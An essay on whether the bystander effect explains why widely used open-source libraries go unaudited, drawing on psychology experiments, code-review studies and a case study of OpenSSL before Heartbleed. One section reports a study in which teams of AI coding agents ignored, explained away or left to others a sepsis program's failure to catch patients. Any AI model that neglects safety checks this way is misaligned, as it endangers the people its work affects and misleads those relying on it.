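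Outside the laboratory, victims usually get help. For *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. Most bystanders did nothing, though. On average, about 16 were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1. The researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention, and their study cannot show whether the same people would have been more willing to act if they had been the only bystander.

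Users of a library usually know that it has other users but can't see what they are doing, like the students on the intercom. In *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, Stalder (2008) reanalysed older experiments on bystanders in this position. Victims had an 89% chance of help from a group and 82% from a lone bystander, and the chance rose with group size. He also found, in three studies of online requests for help, that with more recipients each one was less likely to respond, but the sender was more likely to get help from someone.

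If this carried over to software, a popular library would be more likely than an obscure one to get an audit. But the people in these studies, like those in the volunteering experiments, had all received an appeal that most could easily answer. Stalder's figures for the older experiments also rely on the formula above, which assumes that people decide independently. If a hundred users all believe that the code has already been checked, they may all fail to check it for that reason, leaving the library little safer than if it had one user.

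### Which causes could apply to code

Stalder lists diffusion of responsibility as one cause of the bystander effect, along with taking other people's inaction as a guide and fearing their judgment. Of these, diffusion of responsibility applies most easily to code, because a user only has to know that other users exist. Users may feel even less responsible if they think some of the others are experts. Darley and Latané tested a similar idea by telling five students that the other bystander was a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards. All five still reported the seizure. But the sample was small, and auditing code takes more skill than reporting a seizure. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code*, by a security specialist, warns that few people are qualified to check code for things like encryption.

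People may also take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In another experiment by Latané and Darley, which the forum post *Bystander Apathy* describes, smoke came into a room under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported it. When three real participants sat together, somebody reported it 38% of the time. If each had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting it, the figure would have been 98%. A person sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time.

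Users of a library can't watch one another react, but they can see that nobody has announced a flaw. In the smoke experiment, other people's calm often outweighed visible evidence that something was wrong. Library users usually have no such evidence, so other users' apparent calm may reassure them even more easily.

*Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) presents a model in which fear of looking foolish is enough to produce a bystander effect. Suppose that each onlooker has a 12% chance of disapproving if someone steps in, and that disapproval hurts twice as much as approval pleases. People then act only if the chance that at least one onlooker will disapprove is below a third. That chance is 32% with three onlookers and 40% with four, so people act in front of three but not four. The same fear may stop people from reporting a suspected flaw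 in code on a public page, where thousands could see them proved wrong, though it shouldn't stop them from reading the code in private.

These causes matter only once a bystander has noticed that something is happening. Ng and Clifton note that the bystander effect is most common when a situation is ambiguous and not physically dangerous. That fits code, but even an ambiguous situation gives people something to notice, while an unaudited library looks just like an audited one. *Linus's Bystanders*, a blog post that applies the effect to open source, acknowledges that the experiments were about people visibly in distress. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what people do after they suspect a flaw than about why they never looked for one. When nothing seems wrong, users mostly conclude that there is probably no serious bug because nobody has reported one.

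### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how much this silence should reassure a user. Suppose a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a library has a serious bug. Let q be the chance that someone has checked the library, and let d be the chance that a checker would find and report a bug if there were one. Then, if there is a bug, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − qd. If there is no bug, silence is certain, assuming nobody raises a false alarm. After hearing nothing, the user should put the probability of a bug at

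0.5(1 − qd) / [0.5(1 − qd) + 0.5] = (1 − qd) / (2 − qd)

Suppose a check has an 80% chance of finding a bug that exists (d = 80%). If there was a 90% chance that someone checked, a lack of bug reports lowers the probability of a bug from 50% to about 22%. If there was a 10% chance that someone checked, the probability falls only to about 48%, so the user learns almost nothing.

The difference grows the longer no one reports a bug. The table is based on the assumptions that each year there is a new chance that someone checks the code, and that each check independently has an 80% chance of finding and reporting the bug.

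| Chance of a check each year | Probability of a bug after one silent year | After five silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 40% |
| 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 90% | 22% | 0.2% |

Users who wrongly believe that code has a 90% chance of being checked each year will think, after five years without a reported bug, that a bug is almost impossible. If the chance is really 10%, the probability of a bug is still 40%. Users can therefore be more wrong about an old library with a clean record than about a new one.

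This mistake can prevent a worthwhile audit. Suppose that fixing a bug would be worth 10 to a user, and that an audit would cost 3 and have an 80% chance of finding the bug if it exists. If the probability of a bug is 48%, the audit is worth about 3.8 to the user, which is more than it costs. A user who believes the probability is only 22% will value the audit at about 1.8 and decline to pay for it.

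Silence also means little if the bug is hard to find. Viega gives the example of wu-ftpd, a free program for transferring files. It had fewer than 8,000 lines of code, and hackers and security auditors had examined it many times, but several flaws stayed in it for years. An automated tool flagged one of them as possibly dangerous, but researchers spent a couple of days on it and wrongly concluded that no attacker could use it. If a library has a 50% chance of containing a bug, and we know someone checked it but had only a 20% chance of finding and reporting such a bug, silence lowers the probability to just 44%. Silence is even less reassuring because some people who find a flaw keep it secret so that they can exploit it.

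### How the belief undermines itself

Suppose a hundred users are able to audit a library, and each independently has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 87%, so a lack of reported problems is fairly good evidence that the library is safe. Now suppose 95 of them assume that such a popular library must already have been audited, and stop considering an audit themselves. With five potential auditors left, the chance of at least one audit falls to about 10%.

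The 95 users can't notice the change, because they heard of no problems before and hear of none now. They still trust the lack of reports as if a hundred people might be checking. Any one of them could safely have relied on the rest, but this reasoning fails when nearly everyone follows it. Unlike players in the standard volunteer's dilemma, these users misjudge how likely the others are to act, so they don't start checking to make up for the shortfall.

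Finding a serious flaw can correct the belief, but only after the library has exposed its users. After Heartbleed, Greg DeKoenigsberg, a vice president at the software company Eucalyptus Systems, said that the open-source community had failed to get enough people looking in the right places because it assumed that bugs would be found anyway. A public record of audits could correct users earlier and would make the absence of bug reports more informative. If users think a library has a 50% chance of containing a serious bug, and they know that an auditor with an 80% chance of finding and reporting such a bug has reported none, the probability falls to 17%.

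### When popularity is good evidence

Using a program checks it for some faults. If a fault crashes a program once in every million runs, the chance that it stays hidden through ten million runs is about 0.005%. Users don't have to read the code or feel responsible for checking it, as long as somebody reports the crashes. Microsoft's post describes how Windows can send crash reports to the company, and how more than a million people tested one major update before its release, running it with different programs on thousands of combinations of hardware. Raymond also thought that more users find more bugs because they put a program under strain in more ways.

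Running a program ten million times on ordinary input reveals almost nothing about a fault that only hostile input can trigger. *Dan Geer on Heartbleed and Software Monocultures* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who wrote that "errors are statistical while exploitation is not." An attacker can study the code, work out what input is needed and trigger the fault on the first try.

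Popularity could still make code more secure if it attracted people who look for such flaws on purpose. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It surveyed servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Among servers of the same size and age, the odds of a serious security problem were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 GitHub stars as for one with none. This might be because more people had checked the popular servers, or because careful developers attract more users.

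But popular servers also tended to be larger, and larger servers were more likely to have serious problems. Across 14,353 servers, the correlation between stars and the number of security problems was 0.008, so a server's star count alone is almost useless for predicting how many security problems it has. A user choosing between two otherwise similar servers still has some reason to prefer the more popular one.

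## What experiments on reviewers show

The classic bystander experiments are about emergencies. Other researchers have studied people whose job is to check something, such as a program change or a batch of circuit boards, and varied who else shares the job.

### Naming a reviewer at Meta

At Meta, at least one reviewer must accept each change to the company's code. The programmer who made the change can ask a particular person or a whole team to review it. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, suspected that requests to a team were slow because each member thought somebody else would probably deal with them. To test this, they randomly divided about 12,500 programmers into two equal groups. When a programmer in one group asked only a team, software also assigned an individual, chosen at random from the three people it rated as the best reviewers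 for that change. In the other group, the request stayed with the team.

Changes with a named reviewer spent 11.6% less time in review, counting the time they were waiting for reviewers or under review but not the time their authors spent reworking them. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly (p = 0.37). Changes that already had a named reviewer did not measurably slow down, although one developer had worried that the new assignments would take people away from other reviews.

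Rigby and colleagues measured speed and did not count the bugs that reviewers found, so their trial doesn't show whether naming a reviewer makes reviews better. Viewing time didn't change, which suggests that people weren't rushing, but a person can look at code for just as long and take in less of it.

Nobody received extra pay for reviewing, so the result fits diffusion of responsibility better than free riding. But a named reviewer also has a private reason to act, because colleagues can see who is holding up the change. The software chose whom to name using ratings that depended mostly on how long a person had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes and how many reviews had their name on them. These people might have responded faster than a randomly chosen team member. Every request also had an author waiting for an answer, whereas usually nobody is waiting for the audit of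 a library.

An older experiment did count defects. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1995) randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each code inspection, and sometimes had two teams inspect the same code. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997) reports that the reviewers were professional developers and the code was part of a commercial product they were building. Pairs did better than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than pairs. This is odd, because two teams inspecting the same code found few of the same defects, so extra reviewers should have had plenty left to find. Members of the larger teams may have read less carefully, though total effort did rise with the number of reviewers.

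### Checking what someone else has checked

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) studied something close to the bystander assumption in a laboratory. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for defects such as scratches and bad soldering. About half of the students worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The marks were correct and complete for the first 240 images, but five defects in the last 80 had no mark.

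Students who worked alone found an average of 4.23 of these five defects, and those who worked after the robot found 3.30. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much of each image they searched, how long they took or how responsible they said they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot looked at the boards but paid less attention to them. If so, Meta's reviewers could also have kept up their viewing time while reading less carefully.

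The evidence is thin, however. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which considers only a difference in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The students' experience during the task could also explain the result. Cymek (2024) notes in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* that people who rarely find anything tend to miss more. Students who worked alone had been finding defects throughout the session, while the others had gone through 240 images with no unmarked defects to find.

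Cymek's later paper describes two more experiments. In each, about 60 people searched noisy images for the letter E, a task that imitated breast-cancer screening, where tumours are rare and hard to see. Some people worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with the second person inspecting the images after the first. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked, and Cymek found no sign that either tried less hard than people working alone. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for single inspectors. Two people working independently at the single inspectors' rate would have found about 64%.

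In the second experiment, the second inspector did see marks, supposedly made by the first inspector. The marks showed every target for three-quarters of the session, then stopped appearing, so the second inspector had to find the remaining targets without them.

| Inspector | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | False alarms in the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
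| First of a pair | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second of a pair | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |
| Both members of a pair together | 16.04 | 6.06 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. But about two-thirds of this gap came from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew somebody would see their marks. Second inspectors were only 0.6 seconds faster than people working alone, and they found almost as many targets. A pair found nearly twice as many targets as one person, so the second check was well worth having even if second inspectors relaxed a little.

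Library users usually can't see what other users have checked, so they are more like the pairs in the first experiment, who made as much effort as people working alone. But Cymek's participants had agreed to inspect images and had come to a laboratory to do it. Most library users never start checking, while her results are about how carefully people check once they have started.

Cymek also reviews earlier studies in which the second person's effort depended on how good the first seemed to be. People spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable reader had checked it first, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In another study, participants inspected images of a copper part that a colleague had already inspected. Those told that the colleague was very experienced found as many flaws as those told nothing about the colleague's experience, probably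 because both groups could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. Users who imagine that experts have audited a library usually see no such evidence to correct them.

Sharing a job can cancel the benefit of adding a second person. Cymek describes an experiment in which people had to verify the decisions of an automatic system in a simulated chemical plant. When two people did this at the same time, each checked less, and together they did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

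### Reviewing after an AI

Programmers now often start from a review written by an AI model, so they can see that the code has already been checked. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. The developers did some reviews without help. They started others from a review by GPT-4, or from a complete list of the planted problems, believing that an AI had written the list.

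Developers who started from either list mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while those working without help commented on a much wider range of places. Developers given GPT-4's reviews reported more minor problems but neither more nor fewer serious ones, and they did not save time. The experiment therefore does not show that the AI's review did harm.

Today's models are far better than GPT-4 and would give reviewers better lists. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a paper on AI code reviewers, still cites the experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. Developers narrowed their attention even when the list was complete, so better AI reviews may not solve this problem. A flaw that a very good AI reviewer misses might get less human attention than it would have without the AI.

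### Many eyes and real vulnerabilities

Other researchers have tested Linus's Law on the records of real projects. In *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, Meneely and Williams (2008) examined 15 months of changes by 557 developers to 10,454 files in the kernel, or core, of a version of Linux sold by Red Hat. They traced vulnerabilities reported after the release to 205 of the files, or 2%. Files that many developers had changed were more likely to be vulnerable.

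Meneely and Williams measured this more precisely in later studies, whose abstracts appear in *Publications*, the Rochester Institute of Technology's list of Meneely's papers. In 2009 they reported that Linux files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. In 2010 they added the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, and found that in all three projects, files changed by six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

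These studies counted people who changed a file, and a person who changes code can add a flaw as well as notice one. They therefore provide better evidence on whether extra contributors introduce bugs than on whether extra readers find them. Meneely and seven colleagues counted reviewers instead in a 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. They analysed 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers adjusted for file size.

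This doesn't mean that reviewers cause vulnerabilities. A sensible project assigns more reviewers to riskier files, such as those that handle data from strangers. Suppose a project has 1,000 risky files and 9,000 ordinary ones, and assigns six reviewers to 80% of the risky files and 10% of the ordinary ones, and two to the rest. Suppose also that having six reviewers instead of two halves the chance of a vulnerability in either kind of file.

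| Files | Number | Chance of a vulnerability | Expected vulnerable files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, six reviewers | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Ordinary, six reviewers | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 |
| Risky, two reviewers | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Ordinary, two reviewers | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

About 5% of the files with six reviewers are vulnerable, compared with 1.5% of those with two. A researcher who couldn't tell risky files from ordinary ones would find that files with six reviewers were more than three times as likely to be vulnerable, even though the extra reviewers had halved the chance of a vulnerability in both kinds of file.

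Frequent changes could have a similar effect, since each change brings in reviewers and is another chance to make a mistake. In the Linux study, 27% of the files did not change during the 15 months, and none of those turned out to be vulnerable. Attackers and security researchers may also search important files more thoroughly, so more of the flaws in them become known.

In the Chromium study, files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews that fixed vulnerabilities. A project would probably assign such reviewers to its riskiest files, which would make their record look worse, so the figures may understate how much their skill matters. This finding supports the view that some flaws survive because few readers know how to recognise them.

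In a 2015 study of Chromium, Meneely and two colleagues found that the files with the most ordinary bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. Results about planted problems in small programs, such as those of Tufano and colleagues, may therefore not carry over to security flaws.

### Code that nobody else reviewed

Unlike Chromium, many libraries have few reviewers. Imtiaz and Williams found that few popular packages had every recent update fully reviewed, and that updates tended to have either a lot of review or very little. If every change had the same independent chance of being reviewed, most updates with many changes would have close to the average share of them reviewed. The pattern suggests that some projects routinely review their changes and others rarely do, perhaps because their only maintainer has nobody else to ask. Diffusion of responsibility is a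 poor explanation for missing reviews in one-person projects.

Their figures don't measure how carefully anyone read the code. A reviewer can approve a change and miss its flaw, as happened with the OpenSSL change that caused Heartbleed. Developers who use the code seldom make up for missing reviews. Imtiaz and Williams note that they often accept updates automatically, without a security review, and that checking each update by hand may be impractical for a project with hundreds of dependencies.

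### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can run the same task many times with AI agents, both alone and in teams, which is hard to do with people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it could not do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each would already bring the average to $1,445.

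In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Another AI model read the agents' records to see whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Each of these steps was less common in teams of Mythos Preview agents than when one agent worked alone. Agents in teams that noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent more often than lone agents did. Nine agents together were less likely to run the test than one agent alone, whereas in Darley and Latané's experiment the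 victim's overall chance of getting help hardly depended on the size of the group.

Across all five models, programs written by a single agent caught a share of sepsis cases about 24 percentage points higher than programs written by teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for testing, noticing problems and fixing them, the gap fell to about 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The researchers did not assign the behaviours, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Teams again did worse, but the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

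The researchers also tried to improve the teams. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. It worked better to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, or 32 when the manager also wrote a document of safety requirements. On the news task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the document together closed about two-thirds of the gap.

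This looks like diffusion of responsibility, but the coders may not have assumed that someone else would act. The manager had given each of them one part of the program, and developers train these models to follow instructions closely, so a coder that left another part alone may have been doing its assigned job. The safety lead received a task and the authority to carry it out, as well as a title. A company that names an employee to look after a library would also have to give that person time to read it and a way to get fixes accepted.

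### From colleagues to strangers

The people and agents in these experiments had all received a task, but a library's users are mostly strangers, and no manager can assign one of them to audit it. The experiments make it plausible that naming a responsible person gets a check done sooner, and that people search less carefully when they trust an earlier check. But we can't estimate from them how many of a million strangers would audit a library if they knew nobody else had.

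To test whether libraries go unaudited because people assume someone else has checked them, researchers could take several hundred popular libraries with no public audit and randomly choose half to carry a notice saying that no audit is on record. They could then count how many libraries in each half were audited over the next two years. More audits in the half with notices would point to that assumption, and no difference would point to cost or a lack of skill. The researchers could then offer to pay for audits of some of the remaining libraries, chosen at random, to see how much of the problem was money.

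## OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that programs use to encrypt what they send over a network. When a browser opens an address beginning with "https", it and the website use a standard called TLS (earlier versions were called SSL) to keep outsiders from reading the data they exchange. In 2014, websites very often used OpenSSL for their side of the connection. The project began in 1998 as a continuation of an older free library, SSLeay.

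Apache and Nginx, the two leading free web servers, used OpenSSL, as did popular mail servers, databases and programs for private networks (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, *The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014). OpenSSL was also the standard encryption library on Android phones (Walden, *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, 2020). Google, Yahoo and Netflix all relied on it. Under Varian's model, we would expect at least one user this large to have been auditing the code.

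### A missing length check

A computer with a long-lived connection to another sometimes needs to check that the other is still there. Under Heartbeat, an extension to TLS, one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same text back. The message contains a number for the text's length, then the text, then some padding. OpenSSL copied that number of bytes into its reply without checking that the message contained that many.

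Suppose an attacker sent three letters but claimed to have sent 60,000. The server would send back the three letters, followed by almost 60,000 bytes of whatever came next in its memory. That might include other people's passwords or the private key the site uses to prove its identity. Each request could extract up to about 64 kilobytes, and the attacker could send as many requests as they liked.

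*Heartbleed 101* (Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the fix, which took a few lines of code. A heartbeat message uses 1 byte for its type, 2 for the stated length of its text and at least 16 for padding, so a message with a stated length of L must be at least 1 + 2 + L + 16 bytes long. The corrected code ignores any message shorter than that. In the paper's example, the attacker's message has a stated length of 60,000, which would require at least 60,019 bytes, but the message is only 22 bytes long.

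Robin Seggelmann wrote the faulty code while working on a research project at the University of Münster. In a statement published by his later employer, Deutsche Telekom, he said that he had failed to check the length and that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed his work had also missed the error. The project's logs show that the reviewer was Stephen Henson, according to Grubb's *Man who introduced serious 'Heartbleed' security flaw denies he inserted it deliberately*.

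| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2011 | The Heartbeat code enters OpenSSL |
| March 14, 2012 | OpenSSL releases it in version 1.0.1 |
| March 21, 2014 | Neel Mehta of Google finds the bug, and Google repairs its own servers |
| April 1, 2014 | Google tells the OpenSSL team |
| April 2, 2014 | Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, finds the bug independently |
| April 7, 2014 | OpenSSL releases a corrected version and announces the bug |

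Many sites installed the fix before anyone could scan them, so the share that had been vulnerable can only be estimated. Durumeric and colleagues estimated it at 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular. The upper figure counts sites that still supported heartbeats two days after the announcement (60%) and ran server software known to use OpenSSL (91% of those). The lower figure counts only sites that also supported two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as the bug. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable.

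Codenomicon's figure of 66% was the combined market share of Apache and Nginx, but many of their servers used no encryption or an older version of OpenSSL. Netcraft, which surveys websites, found heartbeats switched on at only 17.5% of SSL sites. Its survey included less popular sites, which may have been slower to upgrade.

### Two thousand dollars a year

The OpenSSL Software Foundation, a company set up to raise money for OpenSSL, typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and also sold support and consulting. Its total revenue had never exceeded $1 million in any of its five years. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation, gave these figures in an essay soon after Heartbleed was announced, in a passage quoted by Yodaiken in *Economics of Free Software*. Accounts of Heartbleed often give the $2,000 in donations as OpenSSL's entire budget, including one by Carvalho and colleagues,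 who repeat the figure from *The New York Times*.

The mistake led Poul-Henning Kamp, a leading developer of the free operating system FreeBSD, to calculate that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's attention for more than half a million lines of code. His *Quality Software Costs Money* presents this as the amount of attention that OpenSSL's maintenance received. But in April 2014 Kamp had reported, in *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software*, that the foundation took in about €700,000 the year before, mostly for consulting and certification.

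The foundation charged $250 an hour, so if it had earned $1 million a year, it could have sold at most 4,000 hours, or 200 times Kamp's estimate. Some of its income went on outside costs such as testing. Two people work about 4,000 hours in a year, and Marquess gave a similar figure for the developers' total labour in a CNN story that McNeil (2014) reposted as *Your Internet security relies on a few volunteers*.

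Little of this work involved looking for faults in the existing code, however. Marquess described four kinds of contract.

| Contract | What the customer paid for | Benefit to other users, by Marquess's account |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Help with problems, for an annual fee | The greatest, because the team would usually fix reported problems anyway, so the fee supported the project |
| Features | Additions such as support for TLS 1.2, a newer version of the standard | Usually considerable, because everyone received the addition |
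| Certification | Approval under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for encryption | Small, with some harm to the main code and less time to improve it |
| Private consulting | Work such as adapting OpenSSL to the customer's own system | Little |

Marquess wrote that, with very few exceptions, these contracts paid for a specific result, not for basic work such as code review, restructuring, security or release management. He named Qualys and PSW Group as the exceptions. Certification brought in the most money. Hudson and Salz (2016), two members of the OpenSSL team, said in *OpenSSL after HeartBleed* that certification had effectively funded the whole project for the previous five years. Kamp was therefore wrong about how much paid work the developers did, but right that hardly anybody was paying them to maintain the code.

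Customers did sometimes pay for public goods, such as TLS 1.2 support, which their competitors would get for free. But a company knows when its product lacks a feature, or when a government agency won't buy it without a certificate. It has no comparable way to notice that nobody has audited the heartbeat code. Paying for features and certificates but not audits is equally consistent with free riding, where a company thinks the risk is too small to pay for, and with the bystander effect, where it thinks somebody else has dealt with it.

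### Work that nobody was free to do

More money would not have solved the problem immediately. When Marquess wrote his essay, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was working on, because none of the few qualified developers was available. At $250 an hour, that is 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one person. Some customers asked whether paying more would help, but the developers put their day jobs, their families and OpenSSL itself ahead of contract work.

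A company that wanted an audit in 2013 might therefore have joined the queue, though it could also have hired outside auditors. Marquess asked companies and governments to fund at least six full-time team members, who could concentrate on OpenSSL without relying on contracts for income. A steady salary, unlike a one-off contract, might have let people leave their day jobs.

Sources disagree about whether OpenSSL had one full-time developer in 2014 or none. Marquess said it had one, Stephen Henson, and Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014) gives the same number. Walden says it had none, and The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) describes a core team of four volunteers.

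Hudson and Salz provide details that reconcile these accounts. OpenSSL had two main developers, both volunteers, and the more active one, Henson, lived on paid consulting about OpenSSL. He counts as a full-time developer in the sense that he spent all his working hours on the library and related contracts, but nobody employed him to maintain it.

According to Walden, the OpenSSL project had almost 1,500 unresolved issues, no release plan and no policy for handling vulnerabilities, and it was still supporting a version from 2005. The team later acknowledged some of these problems in a public roadmap. TechCentral.ie's *OpenSSL Project publishes roadmap to counter criticism* reports that the roadmap listed a lack of code reviews and poor documentation, and that nobody had ever looked at many of the issues in the bug tracker.

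### What the large users contributed

Much of this looks like free riding. Marquess complained about Fortune 1000 companies that built OpenSSL into products they sold, asked its developers for free advice, and had never contributed anything. In the week after the bug became public, about 200 people sent donations, mostly of $5 or $10. The total was about $9,000, enough for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate.

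Schneier goes further in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (2014), writing that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free, but that "no one took the time to review the code after its release." This is probably too strong. Hudson and Salz list outside auditors, and security teams at major organisations that used OpenSSL, among the people who missed the bug. They don't name the auditors or organisations, and as members of the OpenSSL team they had a reason to spread the blame. But people were finding flaws in OpenSSL. By Walden's count, they had reported 66 vulnerabilities in the roughly 16 years before Heartbleed.

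Some large users also worked on the code. Google's copy of OpenSSL contained more than 70 of the company's own changes, and the project had accepted some earlier ones into the main version, as the Google engineer Adam Langley describes in ImperialViolet's *BoringSSL* (2014). Langley had begun tidying up Google's copy before anyone there knew about Heartbleed. Agencies of the US Department of Defense had spent substantial sums over a decade on certifying OpenSSL, though Marquess thought this did not improve its overall quality. These users paid for the work they needed, though the largest should also have needed an audit.

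Kamp's experience suggests one reason a large company might not pay for software it needs. He raised money from the users of Varnish, a free program that helps websites deliver pages quickly. Of the big companies that used it heavily, only one contributed, and smaller companies kept the project going. He argues that the people in charge of a small company are more likely to know which free software it uses, while in a large one a request for money gets lost before it reaches anyone who could approve it.

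A company can have an enormous stake in a library without any one employee both knowing this and controlling a budget, whereas the users in Varian's model know their own stakes. Marc Gaffan, a co-founder of the security company Incapsula, first responded to OpenSSL's troubles by telling CNN that people get what they pay for. It turned out that Incapsula relied on OpenSSL, and Gaffan promised that the company would make its first donation.

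Users will sometimes pay for an audit if someone organises it. Before Heartbleed became public, security researchers had raised almost $60,000 in donations to audit TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting disks. The Register contrasts this with OpenSSL, but also calls auditing OpenSSL's 429,699 lines of code a daunting task. The same sum would probably not have paid for a thorough audit of OpenSSL, but it was 30 times what OpenSSL received in donations in a typical year. People may have given more to the TrueCrypt effort partly because they had a specific audit to pay for.

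### Did users think someone had checked?

The best evidence for the bystander assumption would be statements that OpenSSL's users made before April 2014, when they had no failure to explain. An October 2009 US Department of Defense memo comes closest. The memo, quoted in CMSWire's *Department of Defense (DoD) Memo Highlights Strategic Advantages of Open Source*, told staff who were comparing software to consider that "continuous and broad peer-review enabled by publicly available source code" helps to remove defects that a smaller core team might not notice.

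The department used OpenSSL widely, so the memo shows that one important user believed in broad review of open source before Heartbleed. But the memo was about open source in general and didn't claim that anyone had audited OpenSSL. As Wheeler (2009) pointed out at the time, it said that open source could have advantages but didn't tell staff to choose it over other software. The department also spent money on certification, which suggests that it wasn't relying on volunteer reviewers alone.

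More direct statements of the belief date from after the bug became public. In July 2014, Carvalho and colleagues described a common misconception that "the community" somehow protects open source. The following month, a reader commented on Kamp's article that companies assume open source is well tested and therefore trustworthy. Both describe other people's beliefs with hindsight. They make the bystander assumption plausible, but they are weak evidence that it kept anyone from auditing OpenSSL.

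Hudson and Salz drew a slightly different lesson in 2016: "Assuming that users will review code is clearly a flawed strategy." Here the developers are making the assumption. If developers counted on users to read the code, and users counted on developers to have checked it, each group would have had a reason to do less. This lesson is also hindsight, though Hudson and Salz knew the project well.

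Some programmers clearly believed that OpenSSL was in poor condition. ADMIN Magazine later noted that Kamp had described its problems at FOSDEM 2014, a conference for open-source developers held before Heartbleed became public. In July 2014, Kamp's *Havarirapport Heartbleed* called the code's poor quality "a public secret" that nobody had done anything about. Programmers who knew this can't have assumed that the code was fine. They may have thought that repairing it was somebody else's responsibility or wasn't worth their time. Most users never saw the code, however, and could have gone on believing that it was well maintained.

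### Why reviewers and tools missed it

Neither explanation accounts for people who looked and found nothing. Henson, who knew OpenSSL as well as anyone, reviewed the change and missed the bug. Emilia Käsper, who worked on OpenSSL and at Google, concluded that a review cannot replace an audit. In *We ❤ SSL* (2015), she argues that reviewers aren't trained to find complex bugs and that few people are paid to search important code in order to defend it. But this mistake was simple. Seggelmann called it "quite trivial", and a reviewer who had asked whether the stated length could be false would have seen the problem. Lack of time or attention may explain Henson's oversight better than lack of training.

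Security researchers also had personal reasons to look for bugs themselves rather than leave the search to others. Marquess noted that many of them had examined OpenSSL closely and that any of them would have been proud to find Heartbleed. Facebook and Microsoft sponsored rewards for finding flaws in shared software. Codenomicon bought the address heartbleed.com three days after finding the bug and gave the bug a logo, and Mehta thought this marketing accounted for much of the publicity.

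But the rewards for finding an OpenSSL bug look larger in hindsight, since a researcher choosing what to study in 2012 could not have expected one to make anyone famous. Käsper lists earlier flaws in OpenSSL, including one from 2012 that might have let attackers run their own code on a victim's machine. She attributes the exceptional attention to Heartbleed partly to its branding, to public concern about surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks, and to how easily attackers could use it.

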